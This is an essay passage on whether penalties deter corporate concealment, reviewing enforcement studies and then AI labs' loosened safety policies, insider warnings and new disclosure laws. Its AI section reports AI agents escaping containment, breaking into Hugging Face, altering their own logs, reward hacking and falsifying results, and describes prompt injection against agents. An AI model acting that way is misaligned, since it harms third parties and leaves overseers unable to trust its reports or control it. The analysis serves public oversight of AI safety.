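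Researchers could run a cheaper version with AI agents. Li and colleagues varied how the instructions described the target but not what would happen if someone discovered a false report, so a new experiment could tell some agents that the company would be fined and others that they would be permanently replaced. The results would reveal little about human managers, but they would show an AI lab whether its agents respond to penalties at all.

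## Field data on penalties, inspections and performance pressure

Regulators' records, unlike laboratory experiments, cover managers whose careers are at stake, at thousands of companies over many years. They also contain the best evidence that enforcement changes what companies do.

### What the reviews found

Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, pooled research published before 2012 on whether laws and enforcement reduce corporate crime. Simpson and colleagues summarized 106 studies and sorted the methods of enforcement into categories. The two largest roughly match the two numbers in Becker's rule:

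- Punitive sanctions are formal punishments for a company or a manager, such as a fine, a prosecution or a jail sentence. They mainly affect the penalty on detection.
- Regulatory policy means routine procedures that make discovery more likely, such as inspections, and the agency's budget and staff. It mainly affects the chance of detection.

The results come in two forms. Some studies report a correlation, for example between the number of inspections and the number of violations. Others report the difference between two groups of companies, measured in standard deviations, a unit of how much companies typically vary. In both forms, a positive number means less offending. These are the averages for companies, from studies that compared them at one point in time:

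| Treatment | Type of result | Number of results | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Difference | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
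| Multiple treatments | Correlation | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

A difference of 0.87 is large. If companies' scores follow a bell curve, the average company under the stricter policy does better than about 81% of the others. But the 18 correlations for regulatory policy average slightly below zero, so the apparent effect depends heavily on how researchers measured it. Simpson and colleagues wrote in their summary that regulatory policy had no significant company-level effect, which contradicts their detailed results.

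Inspections can reduce violations and still produce these negative correlations, because inspectors often go where they expect trouble and find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose that factories in one state commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors find 10% of them, so the records show 100. The regulator then doubles its inspections. Violations fall to 700, but inspectors now find 20% of them, so the records show 140 and the policy looks like a failure even though it worked.

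The evidence on punitive sanctions is weak, though the correlations are compatible with a modest deterrent effect. When Simpson and colleagues separated types of crime, penalties significantly deterred financial and environmental offenses in studies of companies. In studies of individuals, penalties were associated with more financial offending. Simpson and colleagues suggest that punishing companies may work better than punishing people for financial crime, which would weaken the case for individual liability, but this finding rests on few studies.

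Simpson and colleagues also found stronger deterrent effects in studies with weaker designs, such as those without statistical controls, and in older studies. Better methods might therefore yield smaller averages than those in the table.

Two years later, the same team updated its analysis in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), using 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single treatment that significantly deterred companies, and the result varied with the type of study. Multiple treatments had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals, so the team recommends a mix of interventions, including regular inspections with an educational element.

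The case for a mixture is weaker than it appears, because "multiple treatments" in the 2014 review included studies that had merged several measures into one score, such as survey answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. These studies don't compare regulators that use several tools with regulators that use one. A merged score also contains less random error than a single question, and that alone can produce a stronger correlation.

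John Braithwaite, who ran the nursing home study with Toni Makkai, thinks the 2016 conclusions are credible given the limits of the data. They also support his theory of regulation, which combines persuasion with punishment. He objects mainly to the call for more consistent measures of corporate crime. He argues in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) that policymakers care more about deaths and injuries than about compliance with safety law, so researchers should also draw on studies of those outcomes.

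*Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2024), a newer review, reports similar results for inspections, which went with better behavior in six of nine studies. Sanctions did so in six of 12, and both studies of naming and shaming found an improvement. These counts don't account for the size or quality of each study, and the search for studies wasn't systematic.

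Some individual studies are more favorable to fines than the averages. Ishwardat and colleagues describe work by Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, who found in 2005 that a sanction on one organization was associated with about two-thirds fewer violations at others. The sanctioned organization improved by about as much. If a fine changes behavior at companies that didn't pay it, someone there must have noticed it and responded.

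Boeing's repeated fines fit a wider pattern. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that many companies offend occasionally, while others offend often or not at all. A company that keeps breaking one kind of rule may lack the expertise to follow it, whereas one that breaks many kinds is more likely to have a problem with its culture or structure. Most of the studies covered only one or two types of offense, so they can't show which explanation applies.

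### Inspections at random

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some workplaces for inspection at random, which avoids the bias that arises when inspectors go where they expect trouble. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

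Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations in the reviews, and it shows that a regulator can change what happens inside a workplace without ruining the company.

A change in a workplace after an inspection doesn't show that fear of a penalty caused it. An inspector can threaten a fine, but can also explain a rule or point out a hazard that everyone on site has stopped noticing. Pointing out the hazard would help even where normalization had set in. To separate these effects, researchers would have to assign some workplaces to inspectors who could give advice but not issue fines.

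Surveys suggest that inspections motivate businesses to comply more than fear of penalties does. In research by Peter May that Ishwardat and colleagues describe, 100% of the American homebuilders surveyed said that a recent inspection had motivated them to comply, but only 29% said the same of fear of penalties. For boatyard operators the figures were 91% and 65%, and for Danish farmers 71% and 40%. Some respondents may not have wanted to admit that they feared fines. The results also may not apply to large corporations, because most of those surveyed ran small businesses, where the person who meets the inspector can often order the repair.

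Large companies may be harder to influence. Five of the eight studies of size in the same review found that larger organizations were less likely to comply. This could be because penalties have less effect on people further down a hierarchy, but it could also be because larger companies have more places where something can go wrong.

### Publicity about other companies

In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, began to publicize large fines. It sent a press release to local media and trade publications whenever a fine reached $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

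*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. Workplaces just above and just below it should be similar in other ways, and their fines are almost the same. Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to have fewer injuries and substantially better compliance. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections for the same improvement in compliance.

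This is probably the best evidence for deterrence in the field data, because the other workplaces changed their behavior without a visit from an inspector. But the difference between a $39,000 fine and a $41,000 one is too small to explain the change. Johnson found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, such as quitting or demanding higher pay. If so, the pressure came from workers as well as the regulator, and a plant manager would have felt it directly.

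The effect may be weaker where workers have less power or hear less news. The American Economic Association points to the decline of unions and the struggles of local news outlets. The effect may also be weaker for violations that don't endanger workers. The infusion pump company's staff don't depend on its pumps, but hospitals do, and they could switch suppliers if they found out about the batteries.

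### Earnings targets and visits from headquarters

A company's share price can fall if it earns less than financial analysts forecast. A company that only just meets the forecast is more likely than others to have strained to meet it. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that such companies had higher rates of injury and illness than companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.

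OHS Insider reports that about one in 24 workers was injured at companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at other companies. The difference is about 46 injuries per 10,000 workers. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

These companies' forecasts weren't randomly assigned, so something else could explain part of the difference. But financial trouble or heavy workloads alone can't explain it, because struggling companies tend to miss their forecasts and booming ones tend to beat them comfortably. The pattern resembles the one among the students, who lied most often when they were one word short. The companies' managers didn't necessarily hide anything, though, and may not have realized that their cuts would injure people.

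Executives can act on misconduct at a distant plant if they learn of it. In *When the Boss Comes to Town*, Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020) studied what happened when a new airline route made a plant easier to reach from headquarters. For example, starting in 2006, a direct flight between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, cut travel time by two hours. Heese and Pérez Cavazos could compare a Philadelphia company's Portland plant with its plants elsewhere, and with Portland plants whose headquarters were in other cities, according to Strategic Finance's *Corporate Misconduct and Manager Visits*.

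Shorter journeys from headquarters reduced violations by only 2% but penalties by 23.4%. Heese and Pérez Cavazos conclude that managers concentrated on reducing the costlier violations. This supports deterrence because it suggests that executives respond to the size of penalties when supervision becomes easier, which is consistent with the economists' reply about redesigning incentives. But regulators tend to impose larger penalties for more harmful violations, so executives who cared only about safety might have made the same choices.

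The effect was strongest at companies with weak control systems, and broadband internet reduced it but did not eliminate it. This fits with structural secrecy, since the violations were presumably visible before anyone from headquarters visited.

At companies under strong performance pressure, however, visits led to more misconduct. Strategic Finance mentions Jack Welch, who as head of General Electric made surprise visits to its plants and had a policy of firing the lowest-performing 10% of staff. A plant manager who expects such a visit has a reason to falsify the numbers before fixing the plant's problems. The study measured flight times, not visits, so it can't show what the visitors asked about.

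### Whether penalties reach managers

The finance researchers Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin followed managers whom American authorities had held responsible for financial misreporting, and reported in 2008 that the great majority lost their jobs. So penalties can reach individuals, at least once the authorities have identified them, but the study can't show how many responsible managers the authorities missed.

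Criminal charges are less common. Prosecutors often settle with a company through a leniency agreement, and they prosecute individuals in only 27% of these cases, according to *Jobs and Punishment*. Suppose detection at the pump company always led to such an agreement, and any prosecution included the manager who hid the test results. With a 10% chance of detection, her chance of prosecution would be 2.7%. The risk of dismissal costs her $60,000 on average, against a gain of $200,000. Prosecution would have to be as bad for her as losing about $5.2 million to offset the remaining $140,000.

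Prison might well be bad enough that even a small chance of it could deter her, but only if she thought about it. Her real chance of prison is also lower, because companies rarely face criminal sanctions, as Kluin and colleagues point out.

Internal sanctions depend on who applies them. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2024), in *The Effect of Supervisors on Employee Misconduct*, studied branches of American financial companies, where supervisors sometimes move between companies. Whether misconduct follows them or stays behind helps separate the supervisor's influence from the company's. Supervisors explained twice as much of the variation in misconduct as companies did.

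An earlier draft, *Supervisor Informal Authority and Employee Financial Misconduct* (2020), includes a stricter test in which supervisors and companies mattered about equally. It also reports that, for the hiring and departure of employees with a record of misconduct, supervisors explained more than six times as much of the variation as companies did. Whether someone loses a job over misconduct may therefore depend largely on their immediate boss.

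This helps explain how a firm-level penalty could fail to reach employees, but it doesn't prove that such penalties are useless. Like the nursing home study, it would not detect the effect of a threat that had made every company more careful. Kutter also found, in enforcement data from more than 50 American federal agencies, that individual chief executives affect how often and how seriously their companies break the law.

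The draft includes one encouraging result about training. In 2010, a qualifying exam that many supervisors take reduced its coverage of ethics and industry rules. Within the same company and year, branches had less misconduct if their supervisor had passed the older version. Experience didn't explain the difference.

### When better concealment looks like compliance

Most of these studies count detected violations. In the state with 1,000 violations a year, inspectors found 10%, so the records showed 100. Suppose the regulator triples its fines and managers respond by hiding violations more carefully, so that inspectors find only 6% and the records show 60. A researcher would report that larger fines had reduced violations by 40%, although the true number hadn't changed.

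Recorded violations also depend on the regulator. Heese, Pérez Cavazos and Pérez Silva (2024) found that OSHA inspectors recorded fewer violations and imposed smaller penalties in sunny weather, apparently because they were in a better mood. Accidents were slightly more common after those inspections, so the workplaces probably weren't safer. Political changes can have a much bigger effect. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services, counted 45 federal actions over financial violations in the second half of 2024 and five in the second half of 2025, too large a drop in one year to be explained by companies becoming more honest.

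The effect of fines is especially hard to measure because a larger fine gives people a stronger reason to hide what they did. American factories, for example, generally measure and report their own water pollution, so a drop in reported violations after a fine could mean cleaner water or less honest reports. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in studies that asked people about their own behavior than in studies of official records. That could be because official records miss hidden offenses, or because people who say they fear penalties may also be more inclined to say they obey the law.

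Braithwaite's advice to look at harm avoids some of this. An injury is harder to hide than a missing safety guard, because the injured worker knows about it and can claim compensation. This makes the evidence from the California inspections more convincing than most of the rest, although employers can still discourage workers from filing claims. The advice helps less when a company hides a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as a battery that has failed only in the lab.

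Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests for years. A researcher using those results in 2013 would have classified the company as compliant and might have concluded that the penalties for cheating were high enough to deter it.

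## Evidence from AI labs

An AI lab can announce looser safety rules, fail to notice a danger even when its own computers have recorded the signs, or conceal a fact it knows. A penalty for concealment would apply only to the third, though critics of the labs often treat all three as the same.

### Standards loosened in public

In early 2026, Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-focused of the large labs, narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could cause a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead," so the promise lapses if a rival catches up. Anthropic published the new wording, so its customers and regulators lost a protection but were not misled about it.

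OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Shorter testing is harder to classify than a published policy, because a lab takes that risk openly only if it discloses how long its testers had. Letting customers assume the old schedule still applies leaves out something they would want to know.

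Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives." He also blames the labs for creating those incentives by resisting laws that would have bound their competitors too.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper that formalizes the argument about incentives. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, each company divides its resources between speed and safety. Finishing first is extremely valuable, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hurts every company, including any that stayed out of the race. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share of its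 resources to speed, so the technology arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

In this model, a company may race even when it expects the race to end badly. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a lab $100 billion, and its rivals' race has a 50% chance of causing one. If the lab stays out, it expects to lose $50 billion. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 52%, but if there is no catastrophe, the lab has a 25% chance of winning $60 billion. Its expected loss is then about $45 billion, so it joins, although it would prefer that nobody raced.

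That result may explain why some executives warn about the technology they are building. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A lab in the model would support a rule that slowed everyone down, because it would then face less pressure to keep up.

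The companies in the model choose how much to spend on safety, not whether to tell the truth about it, so the paper is an argument about production pressure rather than evidence of concealment. It does suggest one motive for concealment. If a company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But if competitors can't check, a company could promise caution, benefit from their slower pace and quietly speed up. Competitors who expected this would ignore the promise.

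### What insiders say about speed

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned in the fall of 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer worked as its models grew more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that failures are inevitable with this approach and that the stakes are rising.

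Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wants AI labs to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

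Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. That is close to Vaughan's picture of NASA, where engineers had to learn about the boosters from the flights. A lab that finds out what its model does by launching it learns in much the same way. On Robinson's account, something can go badly wrong without anyone lying. The complaint that Constantin describes is about care rather than honesty. Robinson's complaint is more informative than most because he worked on transparency and was well placed to notice misleading reports.

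The best-known insider from Anthropic is Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years there. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw his resignation posts. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, quotes his claim that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

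Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied on social media that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Hubinger acknowledged Anthropic has no plan yet. Hubinger was giving his own opinion, not a formal answer from the company.

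On October 5, Coxon and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture in testimony to the New York City Council, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon said that the companies have a startup mindset of "Move fast, break things, fix them later," and that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. At the same hearing, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta said that their products were improving people's lives and that they were intensely focused on safety. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control.

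Both the accusations and the companies' answers were general. Some news coverage calls Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who reveals a hidden fact, but the warnings that ABC News and Deutscher quote are about where the whole industry is heading. Hubinger's reply also shows that the general danger is no secret at Anthropic, since he is a senior researcher there and publicly put a number on it.

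Still, employees can discuss a belief openly online while their company leaves it out of a document where it belongs. Deutscher quotes the investor Azeem Azhar, who argued that an honest Anthropic would list the risk in its S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. Buyers of those shares are entitled to hear about serious risks from the company, even if an employee has already tweeted about them.

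10News reports a complaint from another Anthropic insider, Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned earlier in 2026. Sharma wrote that it had become difficult to ensure that the organization's principles guided what it did. Such a gap between principles and conduct can involve concealment, but it can also be open.

The former employees worked at different companies and agree about the pace, so they are less likely to be just airing personal grievances. But people who resign in protest are a poor sample of a lab's staff. Researchers who think the pace is fine have no reason to write essays about it, and those who have stopped noticing the risks would not report them.

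### Products with known weaknesses

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in December 2025. His essay is partly about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text such as a web page or email, and an AI model that reads the text may follow them. Companies know their models can't reliably resist this, but they let the models take consequential actions anyway.

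In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison quotes Rehberger's explanation that companies gradually become less careful, or stop having a person check the model's work, because most of the time nothing goes wrong and "it worked last time." Rehberger says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

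Rehberger's argument closely matches one step of the Challenger sequence, in which each safe return became the baseline for judging later damage, but the analogy is looser elsewhere. NASA's engineers investigated the erosion after each flight and signed a document accepting it, while the companies Rehberger describes skip the checking. NASA also had a clear standard to depart from, because its engineers had not designed the O-rings to erode at all. AI companies have no comparable specification for how often a model may follow instructions in a stranger's email.

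A company that warns hospitals its agent may follow hidden instructions isn't concealing that weakness, even if the agent is a bad buy. Normalization would lead to concealment if a company's staff had seen so few successful attacks that they sincerely described the agent as secure. They would be misleading customers without knowing it, so the threat of a penalty would be unlikely to stop them.

Rehberger's evidence comes from the products companies sell rather than their employees' internal communications. A company's internal risk reviews would be a better test. If reviewers refused to release a product in 2024 because one attack in 20 succeeded, then approved a similar product with the same failure rate in 2026, that would look like normalization, especially if nobody had recorded a reason for the change.

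### What OpenAI knew about its agents, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into other companies' systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) give the dates when people found out.

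| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges unauthorized messages and reaches the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing | Leaders who know about the outage but not the importance of the messages |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
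| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | Still nobody at OpenAI, by its account |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's investigators |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public | Everyone |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the team had seen in May or did not understand its significance. If so, this is a good example of structural secrecy, because the warning existed inside the company but didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

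That concession is consistent with several explanations of what happened on the team in May. Its members might have reported what they saw, and the report might have been weakened or lost on its way up the hierarchy, as the engineers' doubts were at NASA. They might have kept quiet because raising an alarm would have delayed a training run, which would fit the incentive account. Or they might have seen nothing unusual in the model's behavior. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, a problem known as reward hacking, and OpenAI describes fighting it as "a constant effort." People who fix such problems every week could easily mistake a new danger for another routine case.

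People outside OpenAI may not have been entitled to hear about the May sighting, since the company's timeline shows no break-in at another company until July. Hugging Face was clearly entitled to know by July 13, but a penalty for silence couldn't have prompted OpenAI to report an attack it hadn't noticed.

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about a day after it made the connection, whereas Volkswagen's supervisors gave regulators false explanations for more than a year after the road tests exposed their cars. But OpenAI had much less to gain from silence. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so it had a good chance of eventually tracing the agents, and even a company that cared only about its own interests would have disclosed.

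An incident that no outsider had noticed would better test a lab's honesty. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents escaped from tests, falsified results or did things their users didn't want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It would be useful to know how many the developers reported before anyone asked.

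### What remained in dispute

OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, the same day as an outside review by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents were responsible for the attack, but the reviewers found that about 700 had taken part.

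The two reports also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking online for solutions to their test. The reviewers told Forlini that the agents already had answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to make those answers look legitimate. The agents also worked on altering the logs of their own actions. OpenAI acknowledges that worries about the grader kept many agents going, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. If agents can falsify their logs, a lab could pass false information to a regulator without any employee lying or leaving anything out.

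OpenAI revised its description of the Hugging Face incident several times in August. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services and later said that certain other incidents were separate. Dubach doesn't regard these changes as a failure, because dated corrections, unlike silent ones, preserve a record of what the company knew at each point.

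Some critics thought OpenAI's report left out the most important part. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that it showed little self-reflection about the company's decisions and safety culture. Forlini points out that the report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents. These matter because the agents misbehaved most on tasks that may have been impossible, much as employees do when they can't meet a target honestly.

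The outside review can't establish who knew what. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked at events from June 26 to July 13. Their review excludes the sighting in late May and the week in which OpenAI discovered its responsibility and decided to disclose it. For both periods, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's word. The reviewers had good access for the period they covered. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

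An Australian Senate inquiry may also produce evidence, under more formal conditions. Stan (2026), in *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify*, reports that the inquiry invited Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to appear after an OpenAI agent accessed the country's Medicare statistics portal. The inquiry could establish when OpenAI's staff learned of the access and when they told the Australian government.

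### The three dismissals

About five weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the review, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. All three dispute OpenAI's account of the dismissals.

OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called it a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Huo's summary, the former employees hold that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (*Fired OpenAI employees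 question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The more detailed explanations come from the people OpenAI fired. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets them out:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
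- Balesni said that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a corporation. Their joint letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns to The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The Information had published an article on the subject in September. They worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

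Both versions could be true. Korbak could have broken a rule about what to share with METR, and a manager who disliked METR's findings could have enforced that rule more strictly than usual. To tell whether enforcement was unusually strict, an investigator would check whether OpenAI had fired other employees for similar breaches that didn't involve outside evaluators. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding the details, but outsiders can't judge the case without them.

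METR's review had also been out for weeks before the dismissals, so they didn't keep its findings from the public. They matter more for what employees will do next time. Suppose a researcher has found a worrying test result and is deciding whether to tell an outside evaluator. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that telling the evaluator will lose her a job worth $2 million to her, speaking up has an expected cost of $100,000, while staying quiet may cost her nothing. As at the pump company, a fine on the lab affects her only if her managers respond to it.

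Boeing's certification staff were in a similar position, because the company whose aircraft they might refuse to approve also decided their pay. If OpenAI's remaining employees think Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they will be more careful around evaluators, even if the real reason was something else. A vague explanation makes this worse because they can't tell from it which conversations are safe.

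### When labs slowed down or let outsiders in

OpenAI has not always put its schedule first. After the July incident, it quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In August, it announced tighter limits on internet access during research, stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life, and more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. Constantin reports that around the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

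These decisions count against the idea that OpenAI's staff no longer see misbehaving models as a problem. They are weaker evidence about ordinary launches. NASA also stopped flights when a threat was clear, and put the schedule first only when the evidence was ambiguous. An escaped agent and a failed safety test are both fairly clear signs of a problem. OpenAI's decisions when a model barely passes, or when testers disagree about a result the week before a launch, would be better evidence.

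Labs have also let outsiders see unflattering information before any disaster forced them to. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and nonpublic information, such as how they used those models. METR then published its conclusion that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

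METR did this work between March and June 2026. It was assessing how well the companies monitored their models, so it would be worth finding out whether anyone told METR about the agent that OpenAI's team saw in late May. If nobody did, an outside evaluator may not have received information it had good reason to expect. The next question would be whether the people dealing with METR knew about the agent.

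### No archive and no court record

The testimony from insiders fits the incentive account best, since it is mostly about speed and competition. The most thoroughly described event, the warning that stalled in May, looks like structural secrecy. Nobody has produced documents showing that a lab executive recognized a specific danger and decided to hide it from someone entitled to know.

That absence is weaker evidence than it seems. In September 2015, a reader of Volkswagen's public statements would have blamed a small group of engineers. The public learned about the managers who had approved the software only because prosecutors could seize files and compel answers. No comparable investigation of an AI lab has published its findings, so executive choice is the hardest explanation to confirm or rule out on current evidence.

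The evidence from AI labs is mostly testimony and company statements. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* includes the full ten-hour hearing at which Coxon spoke, with 106 speakers, and OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long. Vaughan's archive on the Challenger accident was far larger, and most of it predated the accident. Volkswagen promised not to contradict its statement of facts, but former AI lab employees and company spokespeople have made no such promise, and both are describing events after a public dispute has begun.

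The record covers the AI agents in more detail than the employees. OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 transcripts from its agents, including their step-by-step reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The public has nothing similar from the employees who saw the first warning, such as the messages they sent in May or the replies they received.

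## Ways to deter concealment at AI labs

Outsiders have seen too few of the AI labs' internal messages to know which account of concealment best fits the labs. California and the European Union still require labs to disclose certain dangers to regulators, and a lab that fails to do so risks a fine. New York will do the same from January 2027.

### What the law threatens now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, these companies must:

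- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and follow it
- summarize their risk assessments in public when they launch a model
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The fine for each violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller developers have some of the same duties but face no fine.

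New York's law is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

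Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is much higher, at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to fine their developers from August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a company for giving it misleading information as well as for breaking the rules.

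None of these laws sets a fine for an employee or executive who conceals something.

| | Maximum fine on the company | Expected fine at 10% detection | Provisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 | Protection for employees who report dangers |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 | Three named contacts who receive official inquiries |
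| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $30 million if turnover is $10 billion | No personal fine |
| White House accord | None | None | None |

An individual who lies to a regulator can still face charges under general fraud law, as Forkner did at Boeing.

In the infusion pump example, a fine had to exceed $200 million to deter the company from concealment and $500 million to make it pay for monitoring. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Hiding a single test result might break several rules at once, but even ten violations would cost only $10 million. The concealment in the example was worth $20 million, so it would be profitable even if detection were certain.

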